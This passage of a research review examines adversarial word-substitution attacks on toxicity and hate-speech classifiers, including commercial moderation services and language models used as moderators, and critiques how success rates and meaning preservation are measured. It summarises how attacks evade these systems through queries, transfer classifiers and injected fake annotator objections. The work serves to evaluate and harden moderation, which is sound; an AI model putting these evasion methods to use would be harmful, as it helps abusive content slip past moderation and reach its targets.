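| Tweets, ToxicTrap | 72.2 | 11.2 | 0.730 | 0.738 |
| Tweets, five other attacks | 72.2 | 6.1 | 0.730 | 0.685 |

Training on ToxicTrap's own examples barely reduced performance on ordinary text. Training on examples from five attacks lowered the attack success rate further, but F1 fell by 0.045 and average recall fell from 0.710 to 0.641, so a platform that adopted it would miss more undisguised abuse.

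The large gains were limited to the tweets. Attacks on the Wikipedia classifiers still succeeded 60% and 72% of the time, which the paper reports only in its appendix. The attacks did become harder. Against the first classifier, they needed 104 queries instead of 48 and changed 13% of the words instead of 7%. Wikipedia comments are longer than tweets, which probably gave the attack more words to try.

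The paper presents the last row of the table as protection against an unseen attack, since none of the five attacks was ToxicTrap. But the five closely resembled ToxicTrap. One was adapted from TextFooler, which uses the same counter-fitted vectors, and another made the same kinds of character changes. The result is little evidence of protection against an attack that takes its substitute words from a different source, such as deleted tweets.

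As in the cyberbullying study, part of the gain may come from flagging altered messages that were no longer abusive. This would barely affect the F1 scores, because ordinary test data contain few such messages.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga instead examine the classifier's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. They switch off one head at a time to identify which heads correct classification depends on and which ones adversarial text exploits.

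### Commercial moderation models in 2025 and 2026

*HateBench*, by Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), tested two commercial services, Perspective and OpenAI's text-moderation model, along with TweetHate, an open hate speech classifier. The test messages were 120 hateful texts that language models had written and all three classifiers had flagged. The attacker could see the target's scores but not its internals.

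TextFooler succeeded on 97% of the messages against each target. Shen and colleagues also checked whether the altered messages were still equally hateful, which neither Rusert's nor Bespalov's team had done. A message passed if it was still hateful and targeted the same group. Three of the researchers judged 450 altered messages from five attacks, and their agreement was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.788 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

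Most of the messages that failed had lost the name of the group they targeted. Classifiers rely heavily on such names, so the attack tends to replace them first. Shen and colleagues therefore also ran a restricted version of TextFooler that could not change these names. The last column of the table is the product of the two rates, which estimates the share of all attacked messages that evaded the classifier and remained as hateful as the originals.

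| Target | Version of TextFooler | Success, % | Equally hateful, % | Both, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Unrestricted | 96.6 | 73.3 | 71 |
| Perspective | Restricted | 85.2 | 95.4 | 81 |
| OpenAI text-moderation | Unrestricted | 97.4 | 92.6 | 90 |
| OpenAI text-moderation | Restricted | 95.5 | 96.2 | 92 |
| TweetHate | Unrestricted | 97.5 | 85.7 | 84 |
| TweetHate | Restricted | 95.2 | 100.0 | 95 |

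The restriction lowered every success rate but raised every estimate in the last column. Judged by success rate alone, the unrestricted attack looks stronger, but it produced fewer messages that did what an attacker wants. The estimates are rough because each rate in the fourth column is based on at most 30 messages, which the researchers judged themselves. They are still much better evidence that abuse can survive word substitution than a similarity score is.

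Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with OpenAI's newer omni-moderation model in place of text-moderation. They used the same 120 messages, then a new random sample of 120 from the same collection. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Target | Version of TextFooler | *HateBench* | Same messages, 2026 | New sample, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Unrestricted | 96.6 | 96.6 | 88.3 |
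| Perspective | Restricted | 85.2 | 85.7 | 76.7 |
| OpenAI (old, then new model) | Unrestricted | 97.4 | 99.1 | 91.7 |
| OpenAI (old, then new model) | Restricted | 95.5 | 82.5 | 83.3 |
| TweetHate | Unrestricted | 97.5 | 97.5 | 99.1 |
| TweetHate | Restricted | 95.2 | 91.7 | 92.8 |

Perspective was about as vulnerable as before. The clearest change is in OpenAI's results for the restricted attack, which fell by 13 percentage points on the same messages. The unrestricted attack did slightly better than before, but Becker and colleagues suggest that the new model may have been right about some of those messages. When they checked ten themselves, all were still hateful, but only seven still targeted the same group.

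They conclude that the original study slightly overstated its success rates because it had selected messages for OpenAI's text-moderation model with a lower threshold than it used in the attack, so the model already let through six of the 120 messages unaltered. This can't fully explain the difference, because the published rates for that model correspond to fractions of 114 messages, so the original study had apparently left those six out. Perspective's rate also fell on the new sample, although the mistake didn't concern its threshold. With 120 messages, much of the difference may be chance.

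In both studies, an attack on Perspective succeeded only if the message scored below 0.356, a stricter standard than a comment section with a threshold of 0.8 would apply. However, language models wrote all the messages, which were usually much longer than a typical insult in a comment thread. A longer message leaves more room to change words without losing the abuse.

The attack also needs many queries. TextFooler sent Perspective more than 300 for each message, which took over five minutes at the free limit of one query per second. Shen and colleagues point out that a service could detect so many nearly identical texts.

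Both teams therefore also tried a transfer attack. They trained a substitute classifier on the target's classifications of several thousand messages, ran TextFooler on the substitute, and sent only the finished text to the target. In the original study, with the better of two substitutes, the attack succeeded on 47% of messages against Perspective and 33% against text-moderation. On the same messages in 2026, it succeeded on 40% against Perspective and 27% against omni-moderation. The substitute's training messages came from the same collection as the attacked messages, so an attacker with a different kind of text would probably do worse. Neither team reports human ratings for the transferred messages.

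### Large language models as moderators

Platforms can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a message breaks their rules. Becker and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in this way to label their data. On the original study's 7,838 messages, its labels matched the human labels 86% of the time, about as often as those of TweetHate, the best of the specialised classifiers. Its errors were mostly false alarms. It labelled 748 harmless messages hateful and 270 hateful ones harmless.

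GPT-5-mini was not attacked, so its accuracy on unaltered text doesn't show how it would respond to word substitution. A model that takes more account of context might recognise an insult that contains an unfamiliar word. But it might also rely on particular words, which is what makes specialised classifiers vulnerable. The attack success rates for Perspective and omni-moderation don't show which is true of GPT-5-mini, because TextFooler chose its substitutions by querying those models.

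*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tests language models as moderators by having them judge a message and then showing them a made-up objection attributed to a human annotator. It examines whether the objection makes the model clear hateful messages or condemn harmless ones. Unlike in a word-substitution attack, the message stays the same, so any change of verdict is due to the objection, and nobody has to check whether the message is still abusive.

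## How to count a successful attack

The papers described so far use different measures of success, so a reader can't rank the attacks by the reported figures. Shen and colleagues report success rates of about 97%, Rusert and colleagues report a drop in accuracy of up to 46 points on one of their datasets, and Emmery and colleagues report an F1 score that fell from 0.614 to as low as 0.436.

### Four measures

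Suppose a classifier labels *C* of *N* texts correctly, and an attack turns *S* of those correct predictions into errors. The classifier catches TP abusive texts, misses FN, and wrongly flags FP harmless ones.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | *S* / *C* | How many correct predictions can the attacker overturn? |
| Accuracy after attack | (*C* − *S*) / *N* | How many of all the texts does the classifier still get right? |
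| Drop in true positive rate | TP/(TP + FN) before, minus the same after | How much more abuse gets past the classifier? |
| Drop in F1 | 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) before, minus the same after | How much worse is the classifier overall, counting false alarms as well as missed abuse? |

If texts that were already misclassified stay misclassified, the first two measures are linked:

accuracy after attack = accuracy before attack × (1 − attack success rate)

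An attack succeeds against moderation when it changes the classifier's label for an abusive message from abusive to benign. Accuracy also falls when the classifier starts to flag harmless messages, which doesn't help someone evade moderation. Testing only on abusive messages avoids this problem, and accuracy then equals the true positive rate.

A drop in the true positive rate can still understate an attack's effect, because it is a net figure. Emmery and colleagues describe it as the number of messages the classifier caught before the change and missed afterwards, which leaves out any messages it newly catches. Suppose a classifier catches 54 of 100 abusive messages. After word swaps, it misses 10 of those 54 but catches 4 that it had missed before. The rate falls by only 6 percentage points, although the swaps overturned 10 of the 54 correct predictions, or 19%. This can happen whenever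 the swaps aren't chosen by querying the target classifier.

### One attack, several success rates

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines the attack success rate as the percentage of attacks that cause a wrong output. This definition leaves open whether a text that was already misclassified counts as an attack.

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the documentation of a software library for such attacks, works through an example with 200 film reviews. The classifier got 43 wrong to begin with, so the library attacked only the other 157. It succeeded on 128 and failed on 29. Researchers could report this result in at least four ways:

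| Way of counting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct predictions overturned | 128 / 157 | 81.5% |
| Successful attacks as a share of all texts | 128 / 200 | 64.0% |
| Accuracy before minus accuracy after | 78.5% − 14.5% | 64.0 points |
| All errors after the attack | 171 / 200 | 85.5% |

TextAttack uses the first method. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) divides by the total number of sampled texts, and Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, takes the difference between the accuracies before and after the attack. The last row counts the 43 errors that the classifier made without the attack as successes.

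The choice of denominator also matters for toxicity classifiers. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report a 67.9% success rate against a BERT model, based on 5,026 successes out of 7,400 texts. They use the same 7,400 texts for four models of differing accuracy, so the total probably includes texts that a model had already misclassified. The BERT model classified 78% of a balanced test set correctly. If it was equally accurate on the 7,400 texts, and all 5,026 successes came from texts it had classified correctly, the attack overturned about 87% of its correct predictions.

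### Recalculating the table in Mathai et al.

Mathai and colleagues report each sentiment classifier's accuracy before and after their genetic attack, along with the attack's success rate. In all twelve cases, the success rate is exactly 100% minus the accuracy after the attack. Both figures can be right only if they cover the same texts, and the paper doesn't say whether these include the texts that the classifier misclassified before the attack.

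For the char-LSTM on SST, accuracy fell from 75.26% to 26.33%, and the stated success rate is 73.67%. If the accuracies cover all texts, that rate includes the 24.74% of texts the classifier got wrong before the attack, and the attack overturned 65.0% of the correct predictions (48.93 of 75.26 points). If Mathai's team attacked only correctly classified texts, the stated success rate is correct, but 26.33% is the accuracy on those texts alone, and accuracy over all texts would be 19.8% (75.26% × 0.2633).

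The table shows the results of both calculations for every case. All figures are percentages, "genetic" means the version with typing errors, and DWB stands for DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack.

| Classifier and attack | Accuracy before | Stated success | Stated accuracy after | Success, if the accuracies cover all texts | Accuracy over all texts, if the attack skipped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
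| SST, char-LSTM, genetic | 75.26 | 73.67 | 26.33 | 65.0 | 19.8 |
| SST, word-LSTM, genetic | 82.95 | 63.52 | 36.48 | 56.0 | 30.3 |
| SST, elmo-LSTM, genetic | 87.02 | 59.82 | 40.18 | 53.8 | 35.0 |
| IMDB, char-LSTM, genetic | 87.00 | 39.50 | 60.50 | 30.5 | 52.6 |
| IMDB, word-LSTM, genetic | 90.40 | 42.70 | 57.30 | 36.6 | 51.8 |
| IMDB, elmo-LSTM, genetic | 92.34 | 27.15 | 72.85 | 21.1 | 67.3 |
| SST, char-LSTM, DWB | 75.26 | 42.29 | 57.71 | 23.3 | 43.4 |
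| SST, word-LSTM, DWB | 82.95 | 52.21 | 47.79 | 42.4 | 39.6 |
| SST, elmo-LSTM, DWB | 87.02 | 37.31 | 62.69 | 28.0 | 54.6 |
| IMDB, char-LSTM, DWB | 87.00 | 14.70 | 85.30 | 2.0 | 74.2 |
| IMDB, word-LSTM, DWB | 90.40 | 24.90 | 75.10 | 16.9 | 67.9 |
| IMDB, elmo-LSTM, DWB | 92.34 | 14.70 | 85.30 | 7.6 | 78.8 |

Counting only predictions that were correct before the attack lowers the stated success rate most, in relative terms, for DeepWordBug against the char-LSTM on IMDB. If accuracy over all reviews fell from 87% to 85.3%, the attack overturned only 2% of the correct predictions, and 13 points of the stated 14.7% success rate were errors that the classifier made without any attack.

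Excluding errors that existed before the attack would widen the relative lead that the paper claims for Mathai's attack over DeepWordBug, because these errors make up a larger part of a low success rate than of a high one. The average success rates would become 58% for Mathai's attack and 31% for DeepWordBug on SST, and 29% and 9% on IMDB. But the absolute rates would fall, including those for word swaps alone. With the GloVe mutator, they would drop from 39% to 26% on SST and from 22% to 14% on IMDB, assuming that the paper counted successes the same way in that mode.

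The evidence is mixed on which calculation is right. Mathai and colleagues write that they generated altered versions of test-set inputs and recorded the drop in accuracy, which suggests that they counted all texts. However, they attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews, and a percentage of 1,000 reviews has at most one decimal place. Six of the fifteen IMDB success rates, such as 34.82%, have two. Those rates must have a different denominator, perhaps the number of correctly classified reviews. The original accuracy of 92.34% can't be a percentage of 1,000 reviews either, so the figures before and after the attack may not come from the same reviews. The result for the char-LSTM on SST is therefore best cited as a range of 65% to 74%.

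### Several variants and a changed class balance

If an attacker prepares five variants of a message, an evaluation can count each variant separately or count the message as a success if any variant gets through. The second method never gives a lower success rate if every message has the same number of variants, and it often gives a much higher one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities, which depends partly on how each study combines repeated attempts.

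Extra variants also change the balance between classes. The original cyberbullying test set had 561 bullying messages and 8,001 others. The enlarged set had 3,283 bullying messages and the same 8,001 others. (Five variants of 561 messages would make only 2,805, so the larger number must include the originals.)

This change alone raises F1. Suppose a classifier catches 53.7% of the bullying messages and wrongly flags 200 of the 8,001 others. With 561 bullying messages:

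F1 = 2 × 301 / (2 × 301 + 200 + 260) = 0.567

With 3,283 bullying messages and the same error rates, F1 is 0.672. If an attack lowers the true positive rate to 42%, F1 falls back to 0.567. Someone comparing the original set with the altered, enlarged one would see no change in F1, although the classifier now misses far more bullying.

Emmery and colleagues mention in a footnote that they matched the number of unaltered test messages in this experiment. That may be why they report two different F1 scores on unaltered messages from the merged corpora, 0.614 and 0.563, for the classifier trained without variants. The true positive rate doesn't have this problem, because it leaves out the harmless messages.

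Accuracy depends on the class balance even more. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's four models scored between 78% and 86% on a test set that was half toxic, but 93% to 95% on the natural mix of Jigsaw's data, which is 7.9% toxic. A model that labelled every comment harmless would score 92.1% on that mix. An attack that made a classifier miss every toxic comment could therefore lower accuracy by at most 7.9 points.

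### Limits on queries and on words

A success rate also depends on how long the attacker may search. When ToxicTrap, the attack from *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, changed words in order of importance, it succeeded on 72% of flagged tweets with about 48 queries per tweet. With beam search, which develops several partly altered texts at once, it succeeded on 90% with about 442 queries. The classifier had caught 97% of the toxic tweets before the attack, so it would still catch about 27% after the first search and 10% after beam search.

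Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared search methods on classifiers of reviews and of sentence pairs while keeping the allowed substitutions the same. The table gives their results for attacks on BERT that used substitutes from WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms. Particle swarm optimisation, like a genetic algorithm, improves a population of texts at once.

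| Search method | Short film reviews: success, % | Queries | Longer Yelp reviews: success, % | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in order of importance | 54.0 | 40 | 54.3 | 238 |
| Beam search, eight texts kept | 65.8 | 303 | 67.3 | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 65.4 | 2,078 | 74.9 | 28,971 |

The number of queries beam search needs grows with the square of the text's length, so it is far more practical for a one-line insult than for a long post. These averages cover only successful attacks. The attacker also makes queries on texts where the search fails, so the total number of queries per success is higher.

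A limit on queries can change which attack looks best. *TextHacker* (2022) found that genetic and swarm searches did far worse than other methods with up to 2,000 queries per text, but improved rapidly beyond that. With 1,000 queries per text, the method from *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) misled the classifiers on at least 200 more of 500 IMDB reviews than its best competitor. If Mathai's search scores 64 new candidates per round, a limit of 1,000 queries would stop it after about 15 of its 60 rounds.

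An attack's success rate can depend more on which substitutions it permits than on how it searches among them. Yoo and colleagues' importance-ranked attack on Yelp reviews succeeded 34% of the time with substitutes from counter-fitted vectors, 54% with WordNet and 92% with HowNet, another lexical database, though the similarity checks also differed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* tightened TextFooler's limits on similarity and grammar, which cut the attack's success rate from over 80% to under 20%. The paper also attributed TextFooler's reported advantage over Alzantot's genetic attack to TextFooler's looser limits. Under equal limits, the genetic search succeeded more often.

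*Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) proposes common limits on the number of synonyms per word, the percentage of words changed and the number of queries. By default, the query limit is the number of synonyms per word times the number of words in the text. With 20 synonyms per word, that allows 240 queries for a 12-word message and 4,600 for a 230-word review. A percentage limit on words also needs a rounding rule for short messages.

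### Access to the target and a random baseline

Shen and colleagues' attack on Perspective succeeded 97% of the time when the attacker queried Perspective itself and 47% of the time when the attacker queried a substitute classifier. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states what the attacker could query.

The denominator problem also recurs with transfer attacks. *TaeBench* (2024) sends ready-made toxic examples to a target and counts every one the target misses as a success, so its success rate is the target's false negative rate. If a target misses 45% of the altered messages but would have missed 20% of the originals, the alterations added only 25 percentage points. Researchers have to run the originals through the same target to measure this difference.

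Comparing an attack with a random baseline shows how much of the attack's success comes from how it chooses words. The baseline should change the same number of words and draw from the same candidates, but without using any classifier. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) comes close to this by limiting both its random attack and its genetic attack to 20% of the words.

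Yoo and colleagues' random baseline visits the words in random order but still queries the target to find the best replacement for each. On Yelp reviews, visiting the words in order of importance instead barely raised the success rate with WordNet, from 53.9% to 54.3%, but raised it from 72.3% to 91.9% with HowNet. Because the baseline uses queries, the comparison doesn't show what an attacker could achieve without any.

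For cyberbullying, the nearest equivalent is the method that mixes dictionary synonyms with random edits. It lowered the true positive rate from 0.537 to 0.498, about 4 points, while the language-model substitutions lowered it by 9 to 18 points. Emmery and colleagues had this method produce about as many variants as the language-model methods, but it took its synonyms from WordNet, so some of the difference may come from the source of the substitutes.

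### The minimum a paper should report

A paper should give raw counts as well as percentages. If a classifier caught 400 of 500 abusive messages before an attack and 240 of the same messages afterwards, readers can calculate both the 32-point drop in the true positive rate and, if no missed message became detectable, the 40% success rate. They also need to know:

- which output and threshold count as "benign", and whether moving from one abuse category to another counts as a success;
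- what happened to messages that the classifier had already missed, and how many changed from missed to caught;
- how many variants each message had, and whether one success among them was enough;
- how many harmless messages were in the test, and how many of them the classifier flagged, if the paper reports accuracy or F1;
- the limits on queries and changed words, the source of the substitutes, and the average number of queries with failed attacks included;
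- what the attacker could see of the target, and how the target classified the unaltered messages;
- the result of random substitutions under the same limits;
- how many of the counted successes people still judged abusive.

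## How to judge whether the meaning survived

Even a careful success count includes altered texts that no longer mean what the originals meant. Most papers try to exclude such texts with a similarity score, usually METEOR, BERTScore or one based on sentence embeddings, because a program can score thousands of pairs in minutes. But all three can give a high score to a text that says the opposite of the original.

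### METEOR

METEOR first pairs identical words in the two texts, then words with the same stem, then WordNet synonyms. From the number of pairs, *m*, it calculates:

*P* = *m* / (number of words in the altered text)

*R* = *m* / (number of words in the original)

*F* = 10*PR* / (*R* + 9*P*)

METEOR = *F* × [1 − 0.5 × (*c* / *m*)³]

Here *c* is again the number of unbroken runs, so a scrambled word order lowers the score. The settings are those of the original 2005 version. When both texts have the same length, *P*, *R* and *F* are equal, which gives the shorter formula used earlier for the bullying messages.

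Take A4NT's change from "i do believe all you need is love" to "i dont think all you need is love". The six identical words form two runs, "i" and "all you need is love":

METEOR = 6/8 × [1 − 0.5 × (2/6)³] = 0.736

WordNet also lists "believe" and "think" as synonyms. If they count as a pair, *m* rises to 7:

METEOR = 7/8 × [1 − 0.5 × (2/7)³] = 0.865

A faithful rewording, "i really think all you need is love", gets the same two scores as this reversal, because "dont" and "really" each count as one unmatched word. A negation lowers the score even less in a longer text, where one unmatched word in the middle of a 20-word message leaves a score of 0.95.

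The version of METEOR that Shetty and colleagues used has other settings and also credits paraphrases, so it would score the pair somewhat differently.

### BERTScore, and a doubtful citation

BERTScore compares word vectors instead. For every word, it finds the most similar word in the other text, and it averages these similarities in both directions:

*R* = average over the original's words *x* of max cos(*x*, *y*)

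*P* = average over the altered text's words *y* of max cos(*x*, *y*)

BERTScore = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A synonym can therefore count toward the score even if it isn't in any dictionary. But opposites such as "like" and "hate" also tend to have similar vectors. Raw scores fall in the upper part of the scale even for unrelated sentences, so some papers rescale them to start near 0. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is raw or rescaled.

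In the cyberbullying study, Emmery and colleagues published six variants of the message "I don't get why people like u", with the score each received:

| Model that proposed the words | Variant | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | I don't get why they want u | .809 |
| BERT | I don't get why boys hate u | .807 |
| BERT with dropout | I don't get why everyone want u | .862 |
| BERT with dropout | I don't get why you love u | .806 |
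| BART | I don't get why you are u | .700 |
| BART | I don't get why so have u | .634 |

The variant with "hate" scores as well as the ones with "want" and "love", although it turns an insult into something close to sympathy. Emmery and colleagues themselves note that antonyms score about as well as better substitutes. The score is at least lower for the two variants from BART, which make little sense. METEOR with exact matching gives all six variants the same score because each changes the same two words. That score is about 0.74 if the full stop counts as a word.

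The paper does not make clear which metric produced these numbers. It calls the metric BERTScore but cites Sellam and colleagues (2020), who introduced a different one, BLEURT. BLEURT also builds on BERT, but it is trained on human ratings of sentence pairs, and it processes the two texts together to output a single number. The paper's one-line description, a similarity based on a language model's encoding of the sentences, could fit either metric. A reliable comparison with another paper's BERTScore would require recomputing the scores from the released data. The problem with "hate" applies to either metric.

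BLEURT can also give high scores to texts whose meaning has changed. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports a BLEURT-based similarity of 0.84 for its attack on a hardened fact-checking classifier. BeamAttack had the best overall score of the four attacks the paper compared, based on this similarity, the success rate and a spelling measure. In the human evaluation described earlier, which drew almost entirely on these texts, 7% kept their meaning, the lowest result of any team in the competition. DeepWordBug's misspellings had a similarity of 0.83. BeamAttack also used BLEURT to choose among its successful texts, so its high BLEURT score was partly a result of that selection.

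### Sentence embeddings

With sentence embeddings, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, *e*₁ and *e*₂:

similarity = (*e*₁ · *e*₂) / (‖*e*₁‖ × ‖*e*₂‖)

Most attacks use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) to check whether the meaning survived. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, used it to compare "This movie is so good" with two altered versions. "This movie is so bad" scored 0.90 and "This movie is so tasty" scored 0.89. They attribute the high score for "bad" to the encoders' training, which consists largely of predicting text from its surroundings and so leaves opposites close together. TextFooler requires a similarity equivalent to a cosine of at least 0.878, so this check alone would accept "bad".

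Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this on a larger scale. They took news texts that TextFooler had attacked and replaced between one and ten of the attacked words with synonyms, antonyms or random words. As the number of replacements grew, USE similarity fell at nearly the same rate for antonyms as for synonyms. Even after ten replacements with random common words, similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and many attacks use a minimum similarity of about 0.85 or lower.

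The counter-fitted word vectors behind TextFooler's candidates did much better on antonyms. Chiang and Lee measured how well a similarity threshold separates true synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The vectors scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against synonyms of the wrong sense. A filter that uses them should therefore stop "good" from becoming "bad", but it would often miss errors like ToxicTrap's replacement of a slur with "levee". Negation needs a separate check, because "do" and "dont" are not antonyms.

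A more direct test is entailment, in which a model classifies one text as following from another, contradicting it, or neither. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) prefers this to similarity scores for checking reworded medical questions. Entailment handles negation and antonyms better because contradiction is one of the possible labels. But the entailment model also makes mistakes, and an attack that searches for texts the model accepts will tend to find some of those mistakes.

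### How averages mislead

Suppose an attack runs on 100 messages and leaves 60 unchanged. Of the 40 it changes, 20 mislead the classifier, with an average METEOR of 0.60, and the other 20 fail, with an average of 0.80. An unchanged text scores almost exactly 1, so the average over all 100 messages is about 0.88. A reader who sees only this figure learns little about how well the meaning survived in the 20 messages that misled the classifier.

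Averaging similarity over all texts lets unchanged ones raise the score, so a weak attack looks better at preserving meaning than an effective one. The average also hides the texts most likely to have lost their meaning, because texts that fool the classifier often need larger changes than the rest, as Shetty and colleagues found with A4NT. A paper can avoid both problems by reporting similarity only for the texts that fooled the classifier, giving both the mean and the share below a stated limit.

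Damage to the meaning is similarly easy to miss in long texts. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) attacked language models that review scientific papers and concluded that most of its changes kept the meaning. For TextFooler, it reports a BERTScore of 0.9885 with about 8% of the text changed. If 8% of the words were replaced with words that had no similarity to the originals, and all the others matched perfectly, the score would still be 0.92. A lightly edited long text therefore normally scores near 1, even if the edits reverse its verdict.

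A third fault arises when the metric and the attack use the same synonym list. WordNet puts "moron" in the same set as "idiot", "imbecile" and "changeling". An attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet could produce "You park like a changeling every single morning", and METEOR would give it a score of almost 1. "You park like a fool every single morning" is a much better paraphrase, but it gets 0.86 because WordNet lists "fool" in a different set.

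In the cyberbullying study, the method that mixed dictionary synonyms with random edits scored clearly higher on METEOR than the language models did. Emmery and colleagues attribute this to its use of WordNet. A reader who looked only at METEOR would wrongly conclude that dictionary synonyms had preserved the meaning best.

### What people said about the altered texts

*Is BERT Really Robust?* presents TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning. John Morris and colleagues tested that claim in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled the model, showed each beside its original with the differences highlighted, and asked ten crowd workers whether the changes preserved the meaning. Workers answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Morris and colleagues proposed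 that an attack should average at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Alzantot's genetic attack 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Ratings depend heavily on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs, so asking raters about similarity will produce higher ratings than asking whether the meaning is the same. This may explain part of the gap between the ratings in attack papers and those in later studies.

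Later papers sometimes misreport these results. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* cites Morris and colleagues as finding that 38% of altered texts changed in meaning. In the original paper, 38% is the share that introduced grammatical errors.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers rate single word swaps, rather than whole texts, on a scale from 1 to 7. They used 100 swaps from each of four attacks and showed each swap in a short stretch of the surrounding text. TextFooler did best, averaging 3.47, and 24% of its swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with between 3% and 13% for the other three attacks.

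From these judgements they estimated how many complete texts were valid, meaning that every swap in the text was acceptable:

share valid = Σ *p*(*i*) × *q*^*i*

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of successful texts with *i* swaps, and *q* is the probability that a single swap is acceptable. If *q* is 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps 6%, and one with three about 1%. The estimate was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for the weakest attack, so the paper claims that 96% to 99% of the attacks fail to preserve meaning.

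That claim is an extrapolation, since nobody rated complete texts. The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. If good swaps tend to occur together, for example because some sentences are full of words with close synonyms, more texts would be valid than the formula predicts. Hauser and colleagues believe that, if anything, their estimate counts too many texts as valid, because readers judge several changes together more harshly than each one alone.

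The largest study is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, in which Salijona Dyrmishi and colleagues showed texts from nine attacks on review classifiers to 378 participants. Participants identified the correct sentiment for 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. For two attacks that take substitutes from a language model, they were correct 55.4% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing. Participants also rated whether the altered text preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"), and the average rating was 2.11.

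A text can keep its label even when its meaning changes, as happened with TextFooler. Participants identified the correct sentiment in 85.9% of its texts, which was not significantly below the figure for the originals, but their average rating for how well the texts preserved meaning was only 2.47, between "somehow" and "almost". These attacks would probably average better ratings in normal use, because the study deliberately included as many heavily altered texts as lightly altered ones, and ratings of meaning fell as the number of changes rose.

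Chiang and Lee used WordNet instead of raters. They examined 26,600 word swaps in texts that had misled a news-topic classifier. The swaps came from PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet. Only 20% of the new words were synonyms of the original word in the sense it had in that sentence, and 75% were synonyms of some other sense. This standard is strict because WordNet divides senses finely, so some synonyms counted as wrong would still read well. The program that decided which sense applied can also make mistakes.

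### The same test on offensive and hateful tweets

Only the study by Herel and colleagues included abuse. They ran TextFooler on tweets from an offensive-language dataset and a hate speech dataset, as well as on two sets of reviews. Five raters, all native or highly proficient speakers of English, scored up to 100 successful pairs per dataset from 1 to 4, and an average of at least 2.5 counted as preserved meaning. Multiplying the attack success rate by the share of preserved texts gave what the paper calls the real attack success rate. These are the results with USE as the similarity filter:

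| Texts | Attack success, % | Success with meaning preserved, % | Share of successes preserved, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive-language tweets | 75.4 | 20.4 | 27 |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1 | 27.0 | 39 |
| Film review sentences | 96.4 | 41.5 | 43 |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5 | 7.2 | 8 |

According to the abstract, up to 70% of the adversarial examples should be discarded, but in the paper's table the figure is 73% for offensive tweets and 92% for Yelp reviews. Filtering with BERTScore instead of USE made little difference on offensive tweets, where 18.6% of attacks succeeded with the meaning preserved. BERTScore did better on hate speech, where 37.5% did.

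These figures may even be too high, because raters were asked whether the two texts had a similar meaning, the wording that Morris and colleagues advise against. The figures also don't apply directly to evading moderation, because the tweets apparently included harmless ones, so some of the successful attacks would have made the classifier flag a harmless message.

Herel and colleagues blame the encoders and propose their own, which averages the vectors of seven classifiers trained on labelled data. It gives similarity scores of 0.63 for "good" and "bad" and 0.95 for "good" and "tasty". When this encoder was used as the filter, the success rate with meaning preserved rose to 30.7% on offensive tweets and 45.9% on hate speech. Some of the seven classifiers were trained on sentiment data, including Yelp reviews, which probably helps explain why "good" and "bad" lie so far apart and why the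 gain was largest on Yelp. A pair that differs in some other way, such as "moron" and "beginner", would be a harder test.

### Stricter limits

Morris and colleagues made TextFooler's filters stricter, which should improve the texts if weak filters are the problem. Based on people's judgments of which word pairs and altered passages preserved meaning, they raised the minimum similarity between an original word and its substitute from 0.5, in the version they tested, to 0.90, and the minimum between whole texts to 0.98. They also used a grammar checker to reject any change that added an error.

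| Dataset | Rating before (1–5) | Rating after | Success before, % | Success after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Film review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |

The ratings rose to about 4, and the attack lost most of its effectiveness. The limit on word similarity caused most of that loss. On the film review sentences, the attack succeeded 52.9% of the time without this limit, 28.7% without the limit on sentence similarity, and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

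Many of the surviving changes are trivial, such as "film" becoming "films". Chiang and Lee found that the stricter attack often produces wrong verb forms, which the similarity limits favour and the grammar checker misses. When they put an average of 4.4 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker reported about one error.

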